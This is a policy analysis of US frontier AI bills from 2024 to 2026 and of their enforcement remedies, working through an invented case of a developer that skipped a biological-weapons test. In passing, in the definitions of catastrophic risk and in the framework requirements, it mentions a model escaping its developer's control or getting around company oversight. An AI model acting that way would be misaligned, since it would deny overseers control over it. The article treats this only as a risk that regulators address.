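# Penalties and injunctions for pre-release safety duties in US frontier AI bills

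## The bills and the kinds of remedy

Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have written bills on what developers of the most powerful AI models must do before releasing one. Each bill pairs a duty with a remedy. The duty is something the developer must do or refrain from doing, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and the remedy is what a court or an official may do if the developer breaks it. If a strict duty has a weak remedy, a developer may be able to release the model anyway and pay a penalty later, so anyone drafting or judging such a bill has to read the enforcement clause as closely as the duty.

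### Which models and which developers

The bills cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California, New York and Illinois laws all use this figure, according to the law firm alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The Illinois law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. California's SB 1047, the earliest of the bills, also required the computing power to cost more than $100 million.

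Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. It is useful because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do, but training methods improve, so a later model may reach the same abilities with fewer operations. The federal bill of July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. An efficient and dangerous model below the threshold would therefore stay outside the act until Congress amended it.

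Bigger companies have heavier duties. The three state laws set the threshold at $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act has two size categories, and a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall into either, measured over the preceding 36 months. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending.

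The recent bills address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Providing information that anyone could already find elsewhere does not count. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and defined it differently.

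### Why a legislature might act before release

Ordinary law mostly applies after harm has occurred. People injured by a product can sue its maker, and the prospect of paying them gives the maker a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, because a company cannot lose more than it has, and compensation does not undo 50 deaths. Before release, the developer is also often the only party with enough access to test the model. If no law requires it to test, the first evidence of a dangerous ability may come from someone using it.

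The case against pre-release duties starts with their breadth. Complying takes time and money from every covered developer, including those whose models would never have hurt anyone, whereas liability for harm burdens only those whose models did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes lawmakers weighing catastrophic risk and national security against the worry that heavy requirements would slow innovation or weaken American competitiveness. Whether early duties are justified depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and how much pre-release testing can reveal about it, neither of which is well known.

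A duty can also be mandatory without giving the government power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. Even with full staffing, CAISI could not block a model that did badly, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the result. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's staff and tools.

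### The bills and where they stand

In the table, "no release at unreasonable risk" means a deployment prohibition, which forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm, whatever paperwork the developer has filed. A "framework" is a frontier AI framework, the document a developer publishes on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act called this document a safety and security protocol.

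| Bill | Duty before release, in brief | Main dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Dead |
| SB 53 (California) | Framework and transparency report | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, first version (New York) | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Legislature passed it in June 2025 | Superseded before it took effect |
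| RAISE Act, rewritten (New York) | Framework, transparency report, filed disclosure statement | Amended in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Framework, transparency report, annual outside audit | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 7, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (U.S. Senate) | Federal evaluation | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 | Not law |
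| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House) | Framework, transparency report, outside verification | Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others introduced it on July 23, 2026 | Not law |

The three enacted state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law took this form through amendment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test, cut the penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027. A comment on "the RAISE Act" from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that never came into force. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party.

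Both federal bills are still proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. In late August, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

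The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill is easy to confuse with the same senators' GUARD Act, which concerns age checks for chatbots and appears in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The FRONTIER Act matters to state drafters even as a proposal, because it would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets.

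### Four kinds of remedy

A civil penalty is a fine that the government recovers in a civil lawsuit, without a criminal conviction. The government usually has to prove only that the violation more likely happened than not. Damages compensate a victim, but a civil penalty goes to public funds, so it can be due even when there is no victim.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing something. A judge can grant a temporary one within days, as a restraining order or a preliminary injunction, and a permanent one after deciding the case. A party that disobeys is in contempt of court and risks further fines or, for individuals, jail. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

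An emergency order lets a government official suspend or restrict a model without a prior court ruling. The developer can challenge the order but must obey it in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue one on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, another 2026 House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but according to Steptoe's summary, the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such a requirement can work as a harm condition, a clause that makes a remedy available only once harm has happened or is imminent.

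Criminal liability means prosecution and, on conviction, a fine, prison or both. Prosecutors must prove the offense beyond a reasonable doubt, usually including a state of mind such as knowledge or willfulness. Individual executives can be prosecuted, whereas a fine on the company may barely affect them. The FRONTIER Act imposes criminal liability for willful violations of an emergency order.

Of these four, the injunction and the emergency order can stop a release before it happens. Civil penalties and criminal punishment apply only after a breach, but a breach may occur well before release and long before any harm. A developer that was due to publish a framework in January and did not is already in breach, even if its next model is a year off. An attorney general could sue for a penalty at once, but the suit would not by itself delay the model, and a contested case commonly takes months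 or years.

A later punishment can still prevent a release, by making it a bad bargain. Suppose a developer gains an amount *g* by breaking a duty, would owe a penalty *F* if caught, and has a probability *p* of being caught and made to pay. A developer that looks only at money obeys when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

If a developer gains $80 million by skipping a test and releasing two weeks earlier, and has a one in four chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty must exceed $320 million to deter it. Bad publicity, lost customers and the risk of a harsher law also deter, as does fear of prison, since the company cannot serve an executive's sentence. But this reasoning assumes that someone at the company does the calculation correctly. It fails for a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe, or one that thinks coming second in a race would be worse than any fine. An order to stop does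 not depend on the developer's estimate of the odds.

### An invented case

A hypothetical case shows how the remedies differ in practice. A developer earns $20 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI development over the past three years. It has trained a new model using well over 10^26 operations. The computing power for that training would cost $500 million at market prices, and SB 1047 based its fines on this training compute cost. The developer will release the model in 14 days, as a service running on its own computers. Nobody has been harmed, but an employee tells the attorney general that the company skipped a biological-weapons test that its own framework requires.

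Suppose also that every bill in the table is in force, whatever its real status, and that the developer does business in all three states. The developer is then a large developer under each state law and a very large one under the FRONTIER Act, which would require it to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that assesses how well it controls catastrophic risk. The model's cost is five times the threshold in SB 1047's cost test.

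The employee's legal protection depends on the statute. According to Morrison Foerster, SB 53 has whistleblower protections and the rewritten RAISE Act has none. Illinois forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation to the authorities, so a tester would be protected, but an accountant who overheard the same news might not be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the federal bill gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The employee in the invented case makes the call, but might not do so under a statute that protects callers poorly.

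The employee has reported that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. If the report is true, the developer violated the state laws by failing to follow its own framework. The report does not show whether the model is dangerous, since the model might have passed the test. The attorney general therefore has 14 days, fairly good evidence of a breach, and no evidence of danger beyond the missing test result. The attorney general can seek a remedy that requires only a breach, but proving an unreasonable or imminent risk may require the test that the developer skipped.

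Two variants of the case change how useful a late remedy is. In the first, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model. The developer can switch off a service on its own computers after a court rules, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of strangers have downloaded. An order on day 15 is therefore almost useless in this variant, though it still has some use in the original case.

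In the second variant, the developer keeps the model for its own staff. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a remedy tied to deployment would not apply to internal use alone. The bill's emergency orders would also cover internal use. Internal use is still dangerous because someone on staff could misuse the model or the model could escape control. But without a launch date or a public product, the attorney general may have to rely on the employee and any reports the law requires the company to file.

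## Which duties can be broken before release

A court can halt a release only if the law makes the release unlawful or requires something before it that the developer has not done. An emergency order works differently because the order itself makes the release unlawful. Many duties in these bills give a court neither basis for halting a release. For example, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. A developer that conceals an incident in its laboratory breaks the law before release, but it may still lawfully release the model.

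Four types of duty can matter before release. They differ mainly in how closely the wording ties the duty to the release.

| Duty | Basic form | Where it appears | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prohibition | Do not release if the risk is unreasonable | SB 1047; first RAISE Act | The release |
| Testing and care | Before release, assess the model and add safeguards | SB 1047; partly in the first RAISE Act | Release without those steps |
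| Framework and report | Publish a plan and follow it; publish a report by launch day | SB 53; rewritten RAISE Act; SB 315; FRONTIER Act | A missing or broken plan at any time, or a launch without a report |
| Filing | Do not develop, deploy or operate without a filed statement | Rewritten RAISE Act; SB 315; FRONTIER Act | Any of those activities without the filing |

### Deployment prohibitions

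Section 22603(c) of SB 1047's final text prohibited a developer from making a covered model available for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm" (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a shorter prohibition in section 1421(2): a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" where deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025).

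A developer could test its model, find that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, publish that result accurately and still release the model without safeguards. The release would be unlawful under a deployment prohibition, but not under a law that requires only testing and disclosure.

A violation would be hard to prove before release. Neither bill defines "unreasonable risk", and the harm at issue is very large. The first RAISE Act set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It also counted harm by someone other than the developer, such as a terrorist who uses the model, only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented the harm. An attorney general suing before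 release would probably have to argue all of this about an attack that had not happened.

In the invented case, the parties would dispute whether a risk can be unreasonable because nobody has measured it. The developer would argue that risk is a fact about the model, and that the state has little evidence of it without a test result. The attorney general would answer that risk depends on what people know at the time, so it is unreasonable to release a powerful model without checking whether it can help make biological weapons, even if it later turns out to be harmless. Ordinary usage favors the attorney general, since a driver who runs a red light takes an unreasonable risk even when the crossing is empty. The developer's reading would also reward companies for not testing. Neither bill settles the point, but a drafter could do so by letting a court presume an unreasonable risk when a developer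 has not finished the tests in its own protocol.

Timing is also a problem because the developer would not break the prohibition until day 14. Before then, the attorney general would be asking a court to prevent a violation. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a question-and-answer sheet in which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute supported the California bill, says a court could act before a critical harm occurred. One of its examples is a developer having to reduce an unreasonable risk before "continuing commercial distribution", which suggests the model is already on sale.

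### How New York lost its prohibition

A New York governor can propose edits to a bill that lawmakers have passed and negotiate with them before signing it. Governor Kathy Hochul's markup crossed out the entire RAISE Act and substituted text much like California's, according to The American Prospect, which cited sources who had reviewed the markup. City & State New York (2025) described the opening proposal as almost a verbatim copy of SB 53. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the deletions included the prohibition (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

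Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite as a whole. In her approval message, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). She also wanted one standard across states, and called the result "a unified benchmark" with California (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the change for a similar reason, saying it would reduce the patchwork of state rules (*Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, 2025).

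The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the outcome as a gain. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called it a win despite millions of dollars of lobbying by large technology firms, and Bores said in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the law had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators won back some measures that went beyond California's. The final law requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, but it does not restore the prohibition.

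New York removed the prohibition in two steps. The statute that Hochul signed in December 2025 still contained it, as the National Law Review noted at the time. The agreed replacement was a separate bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed the whole article and enacted a new one. It passed the Senate 58 to 1 in January and the Assembly in March, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cooley, confirms that the amended law has no deployment restriction.

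The complaint about specificity has some merit, because "unreasonable risk" does not specify how much testing is enough or what result should make a company stop. But the rewrite left most of that detail to each developer's own framework. Lawmakers could instead have kept the prohibition and named the tests, or protected developers that met a recognized standard. The argument for uniformity is more practical, because a company can run one compliance program for several states. Uniformity also favors whichever state legislates first, and California's first enacted law had no prohibition because Governor Newsom had vetoed the bill that contained one. Illinois then took the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national compliance standard, and none of them prohibits releasing a model that is too dangerous.

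### Testing and reasonable care

Section 22603(b) of SB 1047 required a developer to do four things before releasing a covered model. It had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, back to the model. Each step was a condition of lawful release, so a developer that launched without an assessment would have broken the law whether or not the model was dangerous.

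The first RAISE Act had a similar list in section 1421(1). One item required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", without mentioning reasonable care. On its face, this was stricter than California's version, because a careful developer would still have been in breach if its safeguards were inadequate.

SB 1047 was once stricter. The July 2024 version, as Foley & Lardner (2024) summarized it, called for a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, changed this to "reasonable care". Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every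 harm. Reasonable care, the most common standard in existing injury law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The commentator thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that this standard does not require anyone to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

"Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" lead to different results when good tests are inconclusive. Suppose a developer runs every evaluation that its competitors run, and experts still disagree about whether the model could help make a weapon. The developer probably cannot give reasonable assurance, so it could not comply with the July text. But it may well have taken reasonable care, in which case it could go ahead under the August text unless the separate prohibition in 22603(c) applied. Because a care standard depends on the developer's conduct rather than on what it can show about the model, it is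 weaker against a diligent company with a dangerous model but easier to use against a careless one, since outsiders can learn about conduct without access to the model.

Courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would avert. Suppose again that a developer gives up $80 million by delaying a release to run a test. If the potential harm is $1 billion, the test is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of that harm by more than 8 percentage points. If the potential harm is a $100 billion epidemic, the cut only has to exceed 0.08 points. A developer that skips a biological-weapons test would therefore have trouble defending that choice even if the danger was unlikely, provided the court accepts the $100 billion figure and believes the test would have changed what the developer did.

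In the hypothetical case, the employee's report bears directly on this duty. But SB 1047 required an assessment without naming any test, so the developer may claim that it assessed biological risk in another way. It could also point out that it still has 14 days to run the test. The attorney general could respond by citing section 22603(a)(4), which required the developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written." If the protocol called for the test by a date that has passed, the developer has already broken that duty.

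The August amendments also replaced a duty to detail specific tests before training began with a duty to record specific tests before deployment. Calvin notes that testing is iterative, so a company may not know before training which tests it will need. The change was sensible, but it gave the state less time to act, because a missing test plan could have been a breach months before launch, whereas a missing test record may not be one until launch day.

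### Frameworks and reports

SB 53 replaced these conditions with a duty to publish. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The rewritten RAISE Act, SB 315 and section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act use the same verbs. The California framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased model weights. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them.

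A developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model. A large developer's report must include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under the framework and of their results. This duty can do little to delay a release. A company can publish the report at the moment of launch, so nobody can show a breach beforehand, and a report of alarming results satisfies the law as well as a reassuring one. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act requires a further report when a developer that first released a model as a service later publishes its weights, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. That gives notice of an important change, but the notice may come only when the weights are published.

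The report duty in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no separate start date, so it applies when the act takes effect in 2027. The framework duty begins a year later, on January 1, 2028. Until then, a case about a missing framework would have no basis in the act.

### Can a framework be a condition on release?

The words "comply with" may be the strongest in these laws. California's penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), applies when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." The framework must also describe how the developer reviews assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy." If a company writes in its framework that it will not release a model until the model has passed a certain test, releasing the model without that test is unlawful, even though no official wrote the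 condition.

Whether such a condition exists depends on what the company chose to write. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, observes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general's position in the invented case could therefore turn on one sentence of the framework:

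- "Staff will complete the biological-weapons test by the end of training." Training is over, so the developer has already broken the law.
- "We will not release a model until it has completed the test." The developer breaks the law on day 14 unless it runs the test first.
- "We consider biological risk when deciding whether to release." If the developer considered the risk in any genuine way, there is no breach at all.

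SB 1047 left developers less room. It defined a safety and security protocol to include only documents specifying that developers had to comply with them to train, operate, possess or give outsiders access to the model, so every valid protocol contained a condition on release. Each protocol also had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. A sentence about considering risk would not have been enough. SB 53 has neither requirement, and it gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer the third sentence in the list, because a precise promise creates liability and a vague one creates almost none. Public embarrassment, customers' questions and New York's phrase "in detail" all encourage precision, though it is unknown how far a court would take that phrase.

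### Escape by rewriting

All four framework laws let a developer change its framework, including any firm promise in it, without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish a justification within 30 days, and the state laws also require it to publish the modified text by then. None of the four laws sets a standard for the justification or makes the developer wait before relying on the new version.

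In the hypothetical case, the company could delete the biological-weapons test today, release the model on day 14 and publish the change on day 30, so the public would learn of the change 16 days after the release it allowed.

An attorney general can reply that rewriting the framework does not undo a completed breach, so a company that missed a test due by the end of training still owes a penalty. An attorney general can also argue that only the published version counts, because the statute describes a single framework that the developer must both follow and publish. The 30-day allowance weakens that argument, because it seems to let a change take effect before it is published. The FRONTIER Act gives the published-version argument slightly better support, because its annual audit measures compliance with the framework that the developer has "published."

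The state laws also forbid materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework. A company that leaves its old promise online while secretly following a new one risks breaking that rule, unless it can show that it acted reasonably and in good faith. It faces the same risk at launch, when its transparency report must summarize the assessments it made. An honest summary would omit the biological-weapons test, and a careful reader might notice. None of these points makes the launch itself clearly unlawful.

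The FRONTIER Act does more to limit self-written rules. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department official in charge would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those included a biological-weapons test, a developer could not lawfully delete it. For very large developers, including the one in the invented case, an independent verification organization would also judge whether the framework is adequate, a standard the bill ties to whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization must report at least every six months, but a change made two weeks before a launch could easily fall between reports. Illinois's annual audit has the same weakness and is narrower, since it checks whether the developer has met the law's framework and reporting requirements, not whether the framework is adequate.

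A state could close most of this gap with a one-sentence rule that a change to a framework takes effect only when published and does not apply to any model whose training has already begun. The rule would also prevent a developer from quickly dropping a test that had proved useless, so a drafter might allow changes that an outside auditor approves.

### Filing before operating

The FRONTIER Act contains one duty worded like a license requirement. Under section 4(k), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without having "a current disclosure statement" on file and paying a fee. The rule covers training as well as release. A breach carries a penalty of $10,000 a day and can be proved without expert evidence, because the government keeps a public list of the developers that have filed.

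New York and Illinois have already enacted nearly identical provisions that make it unlawful to release a model until the developer has filed (section 1428 of the rewritten RAISE Act and section 18 of SB 315). Both apply from January 1, 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to say that three state laws contain only transparency duties, since these two also restrict release.

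The filing, however, has almost nothing to do with safety. It lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. In the invented case, the developer has presumably filed, and the missing test doesn't affect that filing. If the developer had forgotten to file, it could complete the form in an afternoon and launch on schedule. The filing isn't government approval either, since nothing in these provisions lets an official reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous.

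The clause could still become a real condition on release if a legislature required the statement to certify, for each new model, that the developer has completed the tests in its framework. New York's regulator might try this without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and section 1429 lets the office make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Illinois has similar wording about the statement's contents. A developer would object, with good reason, that the statute goes on to list ordinary business details and that a safety certificate is a different kind of information. A legislature that wants the certificate should therefore write it into the act.

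### If the model stays in-house

SB 1047 would have treated the internal-use variant of the case much like a release. Its prohibition and its testing duty both covered any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. The final wording plainly covered a company whose engineers used an untested model to write ordinary software, although Foley & Lardner had found the July text unclear about in-house models. The first RAISE Act also covered internal use, because it defined "deploy" to include using a model. Under either bill, the violation could begin on the first day the company used the model for internal work, well before any launch date in the original case.

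The later state laws define deployment as narrowly as the FRONTIER Act does, so under all of them the transparency report is not due while the model stays in-house. The framework duty still applies, and in all three states the framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. If the developer promised a biological-weapons test before wide internal use, skipping it is a breach, though the same problems of vague wording and rewriting apply. The filing duty also applies, because the company is developing and operating the model, but it requires only that the company identify itself.

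State officials may also hear about the risk late. Large developers must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In New York, the regulator must agree to any other schedule. If staff begin using a model the day after one summary is sent, it might not appear in a summary for almost three months. A developer that never assessed the risk would have no assessment to summarize.

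## When an attorney general can sue, and what the office knows by then

In California, New York and Illinois, a breach has no legal consequence until the state attorney general learns of it and sues, because no one else has the right to. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* provides for a penalty in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General." New York's *General Business Law Section 1427* rules out any "private right of action" under the RAISE Act. SB 315 likewise leaves enforcement to the Illinois attorney general.

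The California and New York clauses give the same four grounds for a suit: a missing or defective document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported incident, and failure to follow the developer's own framework. The state does not have to show that anyone was hurt.

People injured by a model can usually sue under ordinary injury law. But a customer, competitor or nonprofit that discovers that a developer skipped a test can only complain to the attorney general. SB 1047 worked much the same way, except that an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for temporary relief.

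Legislators have good reason to exclude private suits. Even a short launch delay can cost a developer millions of dollars, so a rival could profit from a weak case, and a lawyer could file one in the hope of a settlement. But enforcement then depends on the staff, priorities and politics of one office. As a compromise, a bill could let outsiders petition the attorney general and require a written answer within days, or let them sue for a court order but not for money.

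### Shared enforcement under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general sue for a penalty and an injunction "ensuring compliance". A state attorney general could do the same after opting in to receive certain federal reports. The U.S. House text has two opt-ins. The one under section 4 covers frameworks, transparency reports and incidents, and the one under section 5 covers the independent verification organizations.

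Before suing, a state must send its complaint to the federal attorney general and, for section 4 cases, to the Under Secretary of Commerce who would administer the act. If advance notice is not feasible, the state can give notice as it files, so this rule need not delay the suit. The federal attorney general may then join the case and appeal.

The rules on overlapping suits could cause more delay. While a federal suit is pending, no state may sue the same defendant over the same violation. If the state sued first, its case pauses on the shared violations and resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding ruling on the merits. This prevents contradictory judgments, but a federal suit that asked only for a fine would also freeze a state's request to stop a launch. An exception for temporary court orders would solve this.

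The July 2026 text also has two drafting faults:

- Section 4(j)(3)(D) bars state suits during a federal suit brought "under subparagraph (A)", but subparagraph (A) authorizes state suits, not federal ones. A state could argue that the bar never applies. Section 5(p) has the correct cross-reference.
- States opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue, with no deadline. Until those rules exist, a developer could argue that no state has validly opted in.

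The second fault matters more because section 9 would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects. An attorney general who could not opt in might lose the state claim without gaining a federal one.

### The 2024 dispute over suing before harm

In July 2024, the AI developer Anthropic asked Senator Wiener to amend SB 1047 to remove most enforcement before harm occurs. It wanted the state to rely mainly on holding companies liable for catastrophes their models had caused. Courts would consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether it had been careful. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm only against a company that lacked a safety protocol, ignored the one it had, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

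Anthropic argued that AI safety was a young field and nobody yet knew the best tests and safeguards. If the state fined companies for missing a standard, it would have to guess what the standard should be, and companies would work to satisfy officials instead of looking for better methods. Liability for actual harm, Anthropic said, would give them a reason to find out what works.

Critics replied that a bill enforceable only after harm occurred would have added little to ordinary injury law and would have had the same weaknesses against catastrophes.

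Anthropic's argument is strongest against large fines under a vague standard. A company might try in good faith to comply in 2025 and learn only from a 2027 judgment that its testing had not given "reasonable assurance", the phrase in the July bill. The argument is much weaker against an order to run a test the company had promised, because the company learns what it must do before any punishment and loses only some time if the model turns out to be safe.

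Under the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a court could grant an injunction only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The fine based on training compute cost had no such condition. Commentators were therefore only partly right when they reported that the August amendments removed enforcement before harm.

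The final section 22606(a), in the copy from AGORA, reversed this. The attorney general could sue for any violation, and the clause on injunctions did not require harm. The compute-based fine now applied only to a violation that caused harm or was itself an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a breach before release, the amendments therefore made this fine harder to obtain and an injunction easier.

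The later laws also allow suits before harm, but for fewer duties. SB 53 allows them over a missing or ignored framework, false statements, and unreported incidents, which is close to the exceptions Anthropic had been willing to accept in 2024. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require harm for a suit either.

### How the office would find out

The right to sue before harm is useful only if the attorney general has evidence before harm. The table shows when the office would receive each kind of information.

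| Information | Who receives it | Timing relative to release |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's report | Attorney general | Any time, if an employee comes forward |
| Framework or protocol | The public; under SB 1047, also the attorney general | Often months before |
| Unredacted protocol | Attorney general, on request, under SB 1047 | Any time after the request |
| Incident report | Attorney general under SB 1047; another state office in California and New York; the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act | Before release only if something goes wrong in development |
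| Transparency report | The public | Launch day or earlier |
| Annual audit | Varies by bill | Unrelated to the launch date |
| Verification organization's report | Under Secretary and opted-in states | At least every six months |
| First statement of compliance | Attorney general, under SB 1047 | Up to 30 days after release |

Most of these documents show what a developer promised or what it chose to report. An attorney general is most likely to learn from an employee that a developer skipped a test before launch, so enforcement depends heavily on whistleblower protection. SB 1047 protected employees who reported a developer when they had reasonable cause to believe it was breaking its safety duties. It also protected reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even when no law had been broken. These protections covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks.

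Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature. This protects trade secrets and the employees who report, but makes it harder for outsiders to learn if the attorney general received a warning and did nothing.

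Once the office has a tip, it needs documents. SB 1047 entitled the attorney general to see the unredacted protocol and audit report on request. SB 53 only requires developers to keep redacted material for five years, so the office would probably need a subpoena. The FRONTIER Act would give the federal attorney general the verification organization's unredacted report, but states would get a redacted copy. A state could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, which may take 30 days.

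Even SB 1047, which required developers to record their test results, did not entitle the attorney general to see them on request. Developers had to report the outcome of their risk assessment in their first statement of compliance, which could arrive 30 days after launch.

Incident reports can reveal trouble before release, but they often go to an office other than the attorney general's. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass a report to appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the regulator "shall consider" sending reports to the attorney general. A drafter could avoid the delay of forwarding by adding a sentence that requires every report to go to both offices at once.

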